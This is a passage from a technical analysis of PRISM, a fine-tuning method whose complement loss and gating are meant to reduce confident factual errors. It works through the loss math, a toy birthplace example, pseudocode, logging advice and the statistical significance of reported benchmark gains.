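With λ′ = 0.12, the multiplier is 0.88 at p = 0.5, 0.52 at p = 0.8, zero at the resting point, and −1.88 at p = 0.96. The same multiplier applies to every parameter in the network, because training computes all the parameter updates at a token from the gradients on its logits. Leaving the token out of the SFT loss would fix the multiplier at zero. The complement loss instead leaves the SFT update almost unchanged when p is low, shrinks it as p rises, and reverses it above the resting point.

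The formula treats confident errors and confident knowledge the same. Kim, Yun and colleagues found with image classifiers that when the penalized label had high probability, it was often the true one, and the penalty then raised the probability of every false label. They multiplied the loss by 1 − p so that it fades as confidence grows. The same change would remove the ceiling from a PRISM-style complement loss, because the net push would become (1 − p)(1 − λ′p), which is positive for every p below 1 when λ′ is at most 1. A loss with a ceiling must therefore penalize a confident truth as hard as a confident error whenever the annotation marks that truth as risky.

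### The target implied by the loss

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give a way to find out what probabilities a loss is steering the model towards. If a model trains towards a target distribution Q using cross-entropy, the standard measure of mismatch, the gradient on each logit is p(k) − Q(k). Turning this around, any loss with gradient g(k) has an implied target:

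Q(k) = p(k) − g(k)

For ordinary SFT, the gradient on the label token is p − 1, so its target is 1 and every other token's target is 0. Applying the rule to SFT with a complement loss gives

label token: Q = p − [(1 + λ′)p − 1] = 1 − λ′p

other token k: Q(k) = λ′p × p(k)/(1 − p)

The label token's target is a little below 1. The other tokens share the remainder, λ′p, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. These targets change with the model and match its predictions when p reaches p*. If λ′ is above 1, the label's target can be negative, which no model can match, but the resting point p* still exists.

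This target appears in neither paper. It is derived from PRISM's published equations using Xie and colleagues' rule, as is the gradient ascent entry in the table below. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the SFT loss to make a model less likely to produce a given output. Label smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the label and spreads it evenly. Distillation trains the model partly on a teacher model's probabilities.

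| Training loss | Target for the label token | How the rest is shared | Where p settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 1 | nothing left to share | climbs towards 1 |
| SFT with complement loss | 1 − λ′p | in proportion to the model's own other guesses | 1/(1 + λ′) |
| Label smoothing of strength ε | 1 − ε + ε/V | equally among all V tokens in the vocabulary | 1 − ε + ε/V |
| SFT with distillation of strength c | 1 − c + ct, where t is the teacher's probability for the label | in proportion to the teacher's other guesses | 1 − c + ct |
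| Gradient ascent alone | 2p − 1 | the model's own other guesses, each doubled | falls towards 0 |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, label smoothing that takes 0.11 in probability from a birthplace gives each token about one millionth, whether it names a city or is a comma. A complement loss can lower confidence by the same amount, but it gives nearly all the freed probability to plausible answers, because the model already ranks them next. This is an advantage only if those answers are good alternatives. Of the methods in the table, only distillation brings in information about the alternatives from outside the model.

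The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, and its push on the label token is 1 − p, which grows as the token's probability p falls. Adding it to SFT at the same token doesn't help, because the ratio between the two pushes is the same at every value of p. If SFT is stronger, p still climbs towards 1, only more slowly, and if gradient ascent is stronger, p collapses towards 0. The complement loss pushes less as p falls, so combining it with SFT can let p settle between 0 and 1.

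Xie and colleagues do not discuss PRISM, but they analyze similar losses, which multiply the SFT loss at each token by a weight between 0 and 1. They show that the weight sets how much of the target comes from the label. The rest comes from the model's current probabilities, which provide no corrective signal about the alternatives. The multiplier derived above shows that the complement loss has the same limitation, although its multiplier can also become negative.

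### A birthplace where the runner-up is also wrong

In the earlier training answer about Ilse Varga, the label is Graz, but her true birthplace is Linz. The model already gives Graz a probability of 0.96. To keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only five cities, each a single token. The table shows the final probabilities if training continues in small steps until the two losses balance and each logit can move independently.

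| City | Before | Settled at λ′ = 0.12 | Settled at λ′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (label, false) | 0.960 | 0.893 | 0.500 |
| Vienna (false) | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.365 |
| Linz (true) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| Salzburg (false) | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Innsbruck (false) | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.022 |

At λ′ = 0.12, the probability of Graz falls by 0.067. Vienna, which is also wrong, gains 0.041 of that, about 61%, and Linz, the correct answer, gains 0.014, about 21%. The model still answers "Graz" if it always picks its most probable answer. If it samples in proportion to its probabilities, it gives a wrong city 97.6% of the time, down from 99%.

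In the last column, which leaves out the gates, Graz loses nearly half of its probability, and three quarters of that goes to Vienna. The probability of the correct answer rises to 7.6%, and the model now has two strong wrong answers instead of one. The gates could switch the penalty off before Graz's probability fell this far.

If Linz and Vienna changed places in the first column, making the true city the runner-up, the same arithmetic would raise the true city's probability to 6.1% or 36.5%. The penalty helps most when the model had partly learned the right answer and the training data then shifted probability away from it. If the model has learned nothing about the answer, the penalty moves probability from one guess to another. At λ′ = 0.04 the penalty would change almost nothing in either case, because the resting point is 0.96 and Graz's probability is already there.

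### Why the runner-up gains more than its share

Vienna started with half of the probability outside Graz and ended with 57% of it at λ′ = 0.12 and 73% at λ′ = 1. The implied target preserves the existing proportions, so Vienna's extra share comes from the training steps. Each step raises an alternative's logit in proportion to its probability, and adding to a logit multiplies the probability. Vienna starts with twice Linz's probability, so its logit rises twice as fast and its lead widens.

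Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the general phenomenon the squeezing effect. They prove that gradient ascent on a label in a simple softmax classifier always lowers that label's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other label. The effect on the remaining labels depends on the starting distribution. In a demonstration with 50 classes, they first penalized the most probable class. Its probability went mainly to the three other classes that the model already favored, and the rest hardly changed. They then penalized a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The top class's probability rose sharply, and the probabilities of all the others fell, including ones that had been fairly likely.

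They found the second pattern in real language models too, when training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and aims to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, both answers eventually became less likely. To see where the probability went, they fed one model the preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Probability was moving to the tokens that were already most likely, which did not necessarily make a good answer.

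To test the explanation, they first trained a model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would later lower the probability of likely text. The squeezing became weaker. After four epochs of DPO, two AI judges preferred this model's answers to the standard model's in 69% and 60% of comparisons. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that several effects in the simplified classifier appear in real fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already distinguishes from the preferred ones.

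A complement loss mostly avoids the severe form. Gradient ascent pushes at almost full strength on a token with a probability of 0.00001, whereas the complement push on that token is 0.00001 times its weight. The top-choice gate excludes such tokens entirely. The milder pattern remains, in which probability moves from the top choice to the next few.

Even the milder pattern of squeezing begins only when the label's probability p is above p*. Ren and Sutherland note that upward and downward pressures cancel when they act in the same context, but they leave the details of that interaction to later work. In PRISM, SFT and the penalty always act on the same token in the same context. While p is below p*, their combined effect raises the label's probability and lowers that of the alternatives, as in ordinary SFT. A new claim that starts below p* will therefore approach that ceiling and stop there.

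The tokens that start above the ceiling are mostly ones the model was sure of before fine-tuning, including tokens in true claims wrongly marked as risky. In the earlier example of Marie Curie's birthplace, a complement loss with λ′ = 0.12 would lower Warsaw's probability from 0.95 to 0.89 and give most of the difference to the next most likely city. Training on other examples can also push a token above its ceiling, since all examples update the same parameters.

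These calculations treat one position at a time. They don't show how millions of small updates combine in a network with shared parameters, or how a penalty on one person's birthplace affects the answer about another's. Xu and colleagues report benchmark scores but not token probabilities, so their results can't show where the probability went.

### Letting a teacher choose the alternatives

Xie and colleagues propose a method, TARGET-SFT, that addresses the lack of outside information. Their target trusts the label in proportion to the model's own probability for it and leaves the rest to a blend of two models:

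Q = p × (label) + (1 − p) × (blend)

For each token, the blend raises the model's probability to the power 1 − η and the teacher's to the power η, multiplies the two, and rescales the products so they add up to one across all tokens. The blend equals the model's distribution when η = 0 and the teacher's when η = 1. The teacher was usually the released, instruction-tuned version of the model being trained.

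They compared this with three other methods in ten combinations of model and training data, six in mathematics and four in medicine. One of the three, probability-weighted SFT, multiplies the SFT loss at each token by p, so that the model barely imitates tokens it finds unlikely. TARGET-SFT had the highest average accuracy in all ten. Three of them show how much the other methods varied:

| Model and subject | Before training | SFT | Probability-weighted SFT | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
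|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, mathematics | 14.9% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 30.8% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 22.6% | 47.4% | 38.6% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 48.5% | 40.4% | 47.4% | 50.2% | 52.7% |

The results suggest that the choice of alternatives matters, since probability-weighted SFT places the same trust in the label but lets the model distribute the remaining probability. However, TARGET-SFT has access to a second, better-trained model, which probability-weighted SFT lacks. The gain over ordinary SFT for Llama was only 0.3 points. All the scores measure accuracy on reasoning tests, so they don't show whether the method makes a model less confident when it is wrong.

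The equation gives a reason to doubt that TARGET-SFT would correct confident factual errors. The label token's target is p plus a share of the remainder, so it is never below p. Suppose the model has settled at 0.893 for Graz and the teacher gives Linz a probability of 0.8 and Graz 0.05. With η = 0.5, the target for Graz is still about 0.94, and training would raise the model's confidence in the error. A complement loss acts on labels to which the model has come to assign high probability, while TARGET-SFT relies less on labels with low probability.

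Ordinary distillation, restricted to the marked tokens, could both lower the label's probability and raise that of a better alternative. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues test that combination. The teacher would have to be a model that did not write the training answers, because a model that wrote "Graz" would probably assign most of the probability to Graz again.

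## Gates, weight and the training run

PRISM applies the complement loss to a token marked as risky only while two gates are both open. Each gate is a yes-or-no test that depends on the model's current probabilities.

### The two gates

The preference gate opens when the label token is the model's top choice, meaning that its probability p is higher than q, the probability of the most probable competing token. Xu and colleagues want the penalty to act only when the model is already inclined towards the risky claim. If a model gives Vienna 60% and Graz 5%, it is unlikely to write "Graz", so there is no confident error to correct. Penalizing an unlikely token can also cause squeezing, which *SPS* (2026) reports in reinforcement learning as well.

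The consistency gate opens only if the label would still be the top choice after its probability dropped from p to p × w, where w is the sentence's support weight. This calculation assumes that the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. With the gate, the penalty can lower the model's confidence in a claim without replacing the top choice with another token that may be just as wrong.

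This condition has a simpler form. Let s = q/(1 − p), the competing token's share of all the probability that is not on the label. After the hypothetical change, the other tokens have 1 − pw between them and the competing token has s(1 − pw). The label stays ahead if

pw ≥ s(1 − pw)

and collecting the terms in pw gives

pw ≥ s/(1 + s)

If a label token has p = 0.90 and a competing token has q = 0.05, then s is 0.5 and pw must be at least 0.33.

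| Support weight w | Label after the change | Competing token after the change | Consistency gate | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.23 | open | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.37 | shut | none |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | shut | none |

The same algebra makes the preference gate redundant, so a reimplementation needs only the consistency gate. The condition p > q is equivalent to p > s/(1 + s), and w is at most 1, so any token that passes the consistency gate and has a nonzero penalty also passes the preference gate.

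### The least supported claims escape the penalty

When w is 0, the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is positive, because softmax gives every token some probability. A token in a wholly unsupported sentence therefore never receives the complement penalty. A fully supported token has a penalty weight of 0, so the penalty affects only tokens with intermediate risk scores. This is a reading of the published equations. Xu and colleagues did not test it.

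The competing token's probability limits how far up the risk scale the penalty reaches. At p = 0.90, the strongest penalty weight that can pass the gate is 0.90 if the competing token has a probability of 1%, 0.63 if it has 5%, and 0.47 if it has 9%. The limit falls to 0.22 when the model's probability is more evenly split, with 60% on the label and 35% on the competing token. However, the penalty could help most in such cases if the competing token is the right answer.

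The sentence about Ilse Varga's birth had a support weight of 0.2. With Graz at 0.96 and Vienna at 0.02, pw is 0.19, below the gate's threshold of 0.33, so "Graz" would receive no penalty. The earlier calculation, in which Graz settled at 89%, requires a more moderate risk score, such as 0.4.

Tokens that the gate excludes still get the full upward push from SFT unless the developer masks them, or leaves them out of the SFT loss. Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether PRISM does this. One of its two components is called "knowledge masking", and in a stand-alone version used for comparison, it removes risky spans from the SFT loss. In the full method, they describe it as deciding where the correction applies, which could mean only that it selects the marked tokens. If the SFT loss covers the whole answer, as in their objective, the model learns a wholly unsupported birthplace just as it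 would in ordinary training. If masking removes the birthplace from the SFT loss, the model gets no direct training on it in either direction. At moderate risk, masking would also leave nothing to balance the penalty, which would lower p until the gate shut.

The consistency gate also assumes a much larger drop in probability than the loss causes. For a token with w = 0.6 and p = 0.90, the gate condition assumes that p falls to 0.54, but with λ′ = 0.12 the loss stops lowering it at 0.89. Whenever λ′ is below 1, p settles above 50%, so the penalty alone cannot make another token more likely than the label. At such weights, the gate mainly removes the penalty from the riskiest claims. A developer could drop the gate, keep λ′ below 1 and apply the penalty to those claims too, although nobody has published a test of that version.

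With larger weights, the gate does set a floor on p. If s stays at 0.5 and w is 0.6, the gate shuts when p falls below 0.56, and SFT then raises p again. The label therefore remains the model's most probable token at that position in the training text. If a model that always writes its most probable token answers differently after PRISM training, the difference must come from masking or from the penalty's side effects on other text through shared parameters.

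### The combined objective

Let g be 1 for a marked token that passes the gates and 0 for any other marked token. The full training loss is

loss = −(1/N(sft)) Σ log p − (λ/N(fact)) Σ g × (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

The first sum covers the whole answer, and the second covers only the marked tokens. Averaging them separately keeps the complement term from shrinking when an answer contains few facts, but it also concentrates the term on the few marked tokens. The table shows the effect for a 300-token answer with λ = 0.1, w = 0.6 and the gates open.

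| Marked tokens | N(sft)/N(fact) | Effective weight λ′ | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.20 | 0.45 |

The same λ therefore has little effect on a biography dense with facts but a strong effect on the one date in a long piece of advice. In the last row, the consistency gate would usually shut before p reached the resting point. A value of λ that works on one dataset may be too strong or too weak on another with a different density of facts. Choosing the resting point first and calculating λ from it is safer. For a resting point of 0.90, λ′ must be 0.11, and if one token in ten is marked and w is typically 0.6, λ should be about 0.028.

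Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they count the tokens per answer, per batch or per parameter update. Suppose a batch contains two 300-token answers, one with 100 marked tokens and one with 10. Counting per answer gives a token with w = 0.6 a λ′ of 0.12 in the first answer and 1.20 in the second, while counting per batch gives it 0.22 in both. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) specifies such an objective more clearly. Its loss has one term for the tokens where a model commits to an action and another for the reasoning tokens, and the formula divides each term by the number of tokens of that type in one parameter update.

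Ordinary training software can introduce a further error. To save memory, developers often split a batch into mini-batches and add up the gradients before each update. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the correct loss is the total over all mini-batches divided by the total number of tokens. Averaging within each mini-batch and then averaging the results gives a different loss when the mini-batches differ in length. The current documentation for Hugging Face's training library, *Gradient accumulation*, tells users to pass the total token count to any custom loss function, and the software then no longer divides the result by the number of mini-batches. If the SFT term uses that total but the complement term is averaged within each mini-batch, the complement averages are added together without being divided by the number of mini-batches. With eight mini-batches,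 a λ of 0.1 then acts like 0.8.

### Pseudocode

This version counts tokens over the whole optimizer step and assumes that the SFT loss covers every answer token.

```
N_sft  = answer tokens in this optimizer step
N_fact = marked tokens in this optimizer step

for each mini-batch:
    logp = log_softmax(float32(logits))
    lp   = logp at the label tokens
    sft  = -sum(lp) over answer tokens

    p = min(exp(lp), 1 - 1e-6)              # clamp

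    without gradients:                      # gates are constants
        q = highest probability among non-label tokens
        s = q / (1 - p)
        g = 1 if p > q and p * w >= s / (1 + s), else 0

    comp = -sum(g * (1 - w) * log(1 - p)) over marked tokens

    loss = sft / N_sft + lam * comp / max(N_fact, 1)
    backpropagate(loss)

update the parameters
```

The clamp keeps the logarithm finite when p is almost 1. Its limit must be very close to 1, because most software gives no gradient to a value above a clamp, and a limit of 0.99 would remove the loss's gradient on the most confident errors. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format Xu and colleagues used for training, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so a p of 0.999 rounds to 1 and log(1 − p) becomes infinite. The code that Hugging Face published for the ordinary loss converts the logits to 32-bit numbers first, and that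 conversion matters even more for a complement loss. The clamp is unnecessary if the code computes −log(1 − p) directly from the logits, as the log of the summed exponentials of all logits minus the same quantity computed without the label's logit.

Treating the gates as constants means training cannot reduce the loss by opening or closing them. A strict yes-or-no test has no useful gradient anyway. But if a developer replaces it with a smooth function and lets gradients through, training can reduce the penalty by making the competing token more likely until the gate closes, which is not the intended effect.

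Labels and marks are also easy to misalign. A language model's output at one position predicts the next token, so the software shifts the labels by one. The span marks and support weights need the same shift. Without it, the penalty for "Graz" applies to the token beside it.

### One pass over the data

Xu and colleagues trained every method with the same settings, starting from base models:

| Setting | Value |
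|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 1 |
| Optimizer | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵, with warm-up over the first 5% of training and cosine decay |
| Batch | 128 examples |
| Maximum length | 32,768 tokens |
| Precision | bfloat16 |

With 265,568 examples, this comes to about 2,075 parameter updates, and each training answer is used only once. If an answer contains a claim to which the model assigns low probability, the preference gate is shut, the claim gets an ordinary SFT update, and there is no later pass in which the penalty could act. In this setup, the penalty mainly affects claims that the base model already favored or that recur across many answers. Training for several epochs would let the penalty act more often, but would also cause more of the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

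The gates also tend to let the penalty through on the later parts of names, which is another reason to leave those parts unmarked. For example, a tokenizer might split "Innsbruck" into "Inns" and "bruck". At "Inns", the model may give the label a probability of 5%, so the gate is shut. If it then gives "bruck" 99% and the next candidate 0.4%, the gate is open at w = 0.6.

### The weight sweep

To choose λ, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five values, including 0, which is plain SFT. Their factual average covers three tests of factual reliability. Their general average covers MMLU, school mathematics, programming and IFEval, a test of instruction following. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the general average without IFEval.

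| λ | Factual average | General average | IFEval | General average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 | 80.20 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 53.42 | 81.16 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 | 81.61 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 51.76 | 80.52 |
| 1 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 54.53 | 80.29 |

Xu and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a larger λ tends to improve factual performance but reduce general capability, though not on every benchmark. They judge 0.1 to give the best balance.

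The factual averages do not show that trend. They span only 0.84 points, and two of the four runs with a penalty score below plain SFT. At λ = 1, ten times the recommended weight, the factual average is 0.09 points above plain SFT. Among the individual tests, accuracy rose by 1.79 points from λ = 0 to λ = 1 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, but fell by 1.51 points on TriviaQA.

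The evidence that the penalty reduces general capability is a little stronger, but most of it comes from IFEval. Without that test, all four runs with a penalty score at least as well as plain SFT. MMLU gives the clearest sign of a decline, falling from 76.19 at λ = 0 to 73.12 at λ = 1, although it peaked at 76.93 at λ = 0.1.

IFEval scores rise and fall by about ten points as λ grows. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, which has about 500 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. The scores in the sweep match whole numbers of prompts out of 541, so the fall from 60.81 to 53.42 is 40 prompts. With 541 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives each score a margin of error of about four points. That is too small to explain the swings, but it excludes variation between training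 runs.

Estimates of that variation differ. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times with different random seeds. At the checkpoints they compared, the standard deviation of the IFEval score ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points. At that level, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 11.6 points between the best and worst of five runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports more variation, with runs that differed only in their seed varying about twice as much as expected from the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. If the same ratio held for IFEval, the swings in the sweep would not be unusual.

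The run at λ = 0.01 gives a rough measure of the noise within the sweep. If about a third of the tokens are marked, λ′ at w = 0.6 is only 0.012, and the penalty acts only on tokens with a probability above 98.8%. The model should then be almost the same as one trained with plain SFT, yet it scored 7.4 points lower on IFEval, 1.9 lower on one factual test and 3.7 higher on programming. If PRISM's masking removes risky spans from the SFT loss, the closest comparison is a run with masking and no penalty, which scored 61.74 on IFEval, 8.3 points above the run at λ = 0.01. It is more likely that single runs in this setup differ by several points for other reasons than that a tiny penalty has a large effect that disappears at ten times the strength. Given that much variation, the gain of 0.48 points in the factual average at λ = 0.1 is too small to attribute to the penalty.

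IFEval scores also depend heavily on the course of training. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, which used long worked solutions to mathematics problems, the average score fell from 64.2 to 35.6 in the first 20 updates and recovered to 68.4 by the end. After one epoch it was 54.3 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 40.5 with 1 × 10⁻⁵. A change in the loss could plausibly move a model along such a curve without affecting how well it follows instructions in the long run. In Xu and colleagues' plain SFT runs, the larger Qwen3-8B scored 45.66 on IFEval, about 15 points below the 4B model, which is consistent with this.

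A λ of 0.1 is a reasonable place to start, but the sweep does not show that it is the best value. A more informative sweep would first run plain SFT with three or more seeds to measure the noise, then run two or three values of λ′ with as many seeds each. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, found that SFT results varied noticeably with the seed and stressed the need for multiple runs.

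### What to log

Benchmark scores come at the end of a run and can't show whether the penalty worked as intended. The quantities below are easy to record because the training code already computes most of them. "Risky" means marked tokens with a low or moderate w, and "safe" means those with w near 1.

| Quantity | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked tokens with gates open, by band of w | Near zero in every band | The run is plain SFT in practice, or the marks are out of line with the labels |
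| The same share at w = 0 | Above zero | The gate code is wrong, or it reads the risk score as the support weight |
| λ′ on tokens with open gates | Varies many times over between updates | The code counts tokens over too few answers |
| Label probability on risky spans | As high as in a run with λ = 0 | The penalty is too weak or seldom active |
| Label probability on safe spans | Falls along with that on risky spans | The penalty is spreading to supported facts |
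| Rank of the label token on risky spans | Drops from first place during training | The gates are not working, or updates from other examples are displacing the label |
| Rank of the label token on safe spans | Drops from first place during training | The model is losing facts it knew |
| Competing token's share s on risky spans | Climbs steadily | One alternative, possibly false, is taking most of the freed probability |
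| Label probability on later parts of names | Falls | The penalty is acting on spelling |
| Average length of generated answers | Much shorter than in a run with λ = 0 | The model's writing habits have changed, which can lower IFEval |

Averages over training batches are hard to compare because each batch contains different facts. A fixed set of a few hundred annotated answers, half from the training data and half held out, solves this. The training half shows whether the penalty changed the tokens it acted on, and the held-out half shows whether the change carried over to new text. The developer should measure both halves at the same points in the penalized run and the run with λ = 0, since ordinary SFT also changes label probabilities.

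The training run should record label probability and rank separately. On a risky span, a fall from 0.95 to 0.89 that leaves the label in first place is the intended effect. A fall from 0.45 to 0.39 could move the label out of first place, and the model would then write something else. Both are drops of 0.06, so an average over the two tokens would hide the difference.

Answer length is worth recording because shorter answers can lower the IFEval score for reasons unrelated to facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary SFT on another dataset cut the average IFEval answer of a Qwen3-4B model from 1,721 characters to 572, and the paper suggests this as one reason for the drop in its score. If answers get shorter and the IFEval score drops in a run with a complement loss, the developer should check which instructions the model now fails. Failures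 concentrated in minimum word counts would point to shorter answers as the cause, rather than the penalty on factual tokens.

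## What the direct test on factual benchmarks shows

Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with three other fine-tuning methods on three base models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. PRISM had the highest average on factual tests for all three models. Its lead over plain SFT was 0.48 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.75 on Qwen3-8B and 1.44 on Llama. However, the 2.75-point gain is measured against an unusually weak SFT run.

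### The methods and the tests

The other two methods are SEAL, which adds a token the model can use to reject targets outside its knowledge, and NOVA, which drops training examples that seem unfamiliar to the base model. Xu and colleagues ran both themselves, but they left out SEAL's beam search, a slower way of generating answers that tracks several candidates at once, and used a ready-made quality scorer for NOVA instead of training one. Both methods might do better in their original form.

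The factual average is the plain mean of the HHEM, PopQA and TriviaQA scores. HHEM is a small model from the company Vectara that judges whether a source text supports a summary of it. It gives each summary a score from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent), and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists 0.5 as the recommended threshold. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vectara uses HHEM to rank models. Each model summarizes short articles from sources such as the BBC and Wikipedia, using only the text supplied, and HHEM estimates the share of summaries that contain hallucinations.

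Xu and colleagues seem to have used Vectara's original set of about 1,000 articles, since eleven of the twelve HHEM scores in their main comparison correspond to whole numbers of summaries out of 1,006. Vectara later replaced that set with a larger and harder one. A model can do well on either set without factual knowledge by staying close to the article's wording.

HHEM makes many mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested the version that Xu and colleagues cite on four sets of summaries labeled by people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 65.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The selection of articles for one set favored those on which HHEM and other detectors had disagreed. Without that set, its balanced accuracy was 70.1%.

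Errors of this size make differences between models look smaller than they are. If HHEM accepts a fraction a of faithful summaries and a fraction b of unfaithful ones, the measured difference in faithfulness is the true difference multiplied by a − b. At a balanced accuracy of 65.8%, a − b is 0.32, so a real improvement of three points would appear as about one. This assumes that HHEM has the same error rates on both models' summaries, which may not hold if the models write in different styles.

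For PopQA and TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues followed the procedure from *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which uses 1,399 PopQA questions about rare entities, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, and 11,313 TriviaQA questions. An answer counts as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's output. A reply of "Vienna or Linz" would get full credit if the reference answer were Linz, and a longer reply has more chances to include the right name.

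With each question, Xu and colleagues supplied the five Wikipedia passages that a search model called Contriever ranked highest. These are therefore retrieval-grounded tests, and a model can often find the answer in the passages. In Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, the top five passages contained the answer for 68.7% of the same PopQA questions and 73.5% of the TriviaQA ones. How much the passages help differs greatly between the two tests:

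| Model | PopQA, no passages | PopQA, with passages | TriviaQA, no passages | TriviaQA, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.8 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 23.6 | 46.7 | 54.5 | 64.1 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 29.3 | 50.8 | 74.3 | 65.7 |

The Llama figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the others from Asai and colleagues. On PopQA, most right answers depend on the passages. *CQC-RAG* (2026) uses the same questions for this reason and describes memory as insufficient for them. On TriviaQA, a model can get many answers from memory or from the passages, and ChatGPT did worse with passages than without. Neither score measures how much a model remembers, because a right answer could have come from the passages.

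### The scores

The general average covers the same four tests as in the weight sweep.

| Base model | Average | SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Factual | 74.01 | 72.96 | 74.35 | 74.49 |
| | General | 75.35 | 76.09 | 74.11 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual | 72.98 | 75.04 | 74.89 | 75.73 |
| | General | 73.86 | 77.19 | 77.78 | 77.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 71.47 | 71.42 | 67.15 | 72.91 |
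| | General | 47.31 | 46.99 | 49.14 | 47.97 |

PopQA accounts for 72% of Qwen3-8B's gain in the factual average. The PopQA score rose from 54.90 to 60.83, which is 83 more correct answers. TriviaQA rose from 69.22 to 71.22, and HHEM, which accounts for 4% of the gain, rose from 94.83 to 95.13.

Xu and colleagues suggest that PRISM helped Qwen3-4B less because its factual scores were already high, with HHEM in the mid-90s. But Qwen3-8B had an even higher HHEM score after plain SFT, and PRISM improved its scores on the question sets instead. Qwen3-4B also had plenty of room to improve on those sets. Its PopQA score rose from 58.54 after SFT to 59.54 with PRISM, while its TriviaQA score slipped from 68.95 to 68.90.

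Some general scores fell. Llama's MMLU score fell from 50.70 to 47.72 and its IFEval score from 45.84 to 43.07. Its general average still rose, because its programming score went up by 7 points and its mathematics score by 1.4. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell from 88.02 to 85.67 and its MMLU score from 78.21 to 77.54. Its general average rose only because its IFEval score went from 45.66 to 61.92. Without IFEval, the average is 83.3 for SFT and 83.1 for PRISM.

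### Which differences exceed sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions that someone could have asked. The standard error (SE) estimates how much a score would typically change with a different sample of the same size. For a model that gets a share a of n questions right,

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

Qwen3-8B answered 54.90% of 1,399 PopQA questions correctly after SFT, which gives a standard error (SE) of 1.33 points. For two models tested on separate samples, the SE of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared SEs, or 1.86 points here. A difference must exceed 1.96 times its SE, or 3.7 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

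This test is too strict for models that answered the same questions. If both models tend to miss the same questions, much of the random error from the choice of questions cancels out when their scores are compared. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Xu and colleagues don't publish results by question, but a rule of thumb gives an approximate paired error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired error is usually close to one model's own SE, which is 1.33 points in this example.

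The table gives the change from SFT to PRISM and the margin it must exceed under each calculation. The HHEM rows assume 1,006 summaries.

| Base model and test | Change | Margin, unpaired | Margin, paired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HHEM | +0.50 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | +1.00 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | −0.05 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, HHEM | +0.30 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | +5.93 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
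| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | +2.00 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HHEM | +1.64 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | +1.57 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | +1.13 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the changes on the two question sets with Qwen3-8B pass both tests. Llama's gain on TriviaQA passes the paired test and narrowly fails the other. No change on Qwen3-4B comes close to passing.

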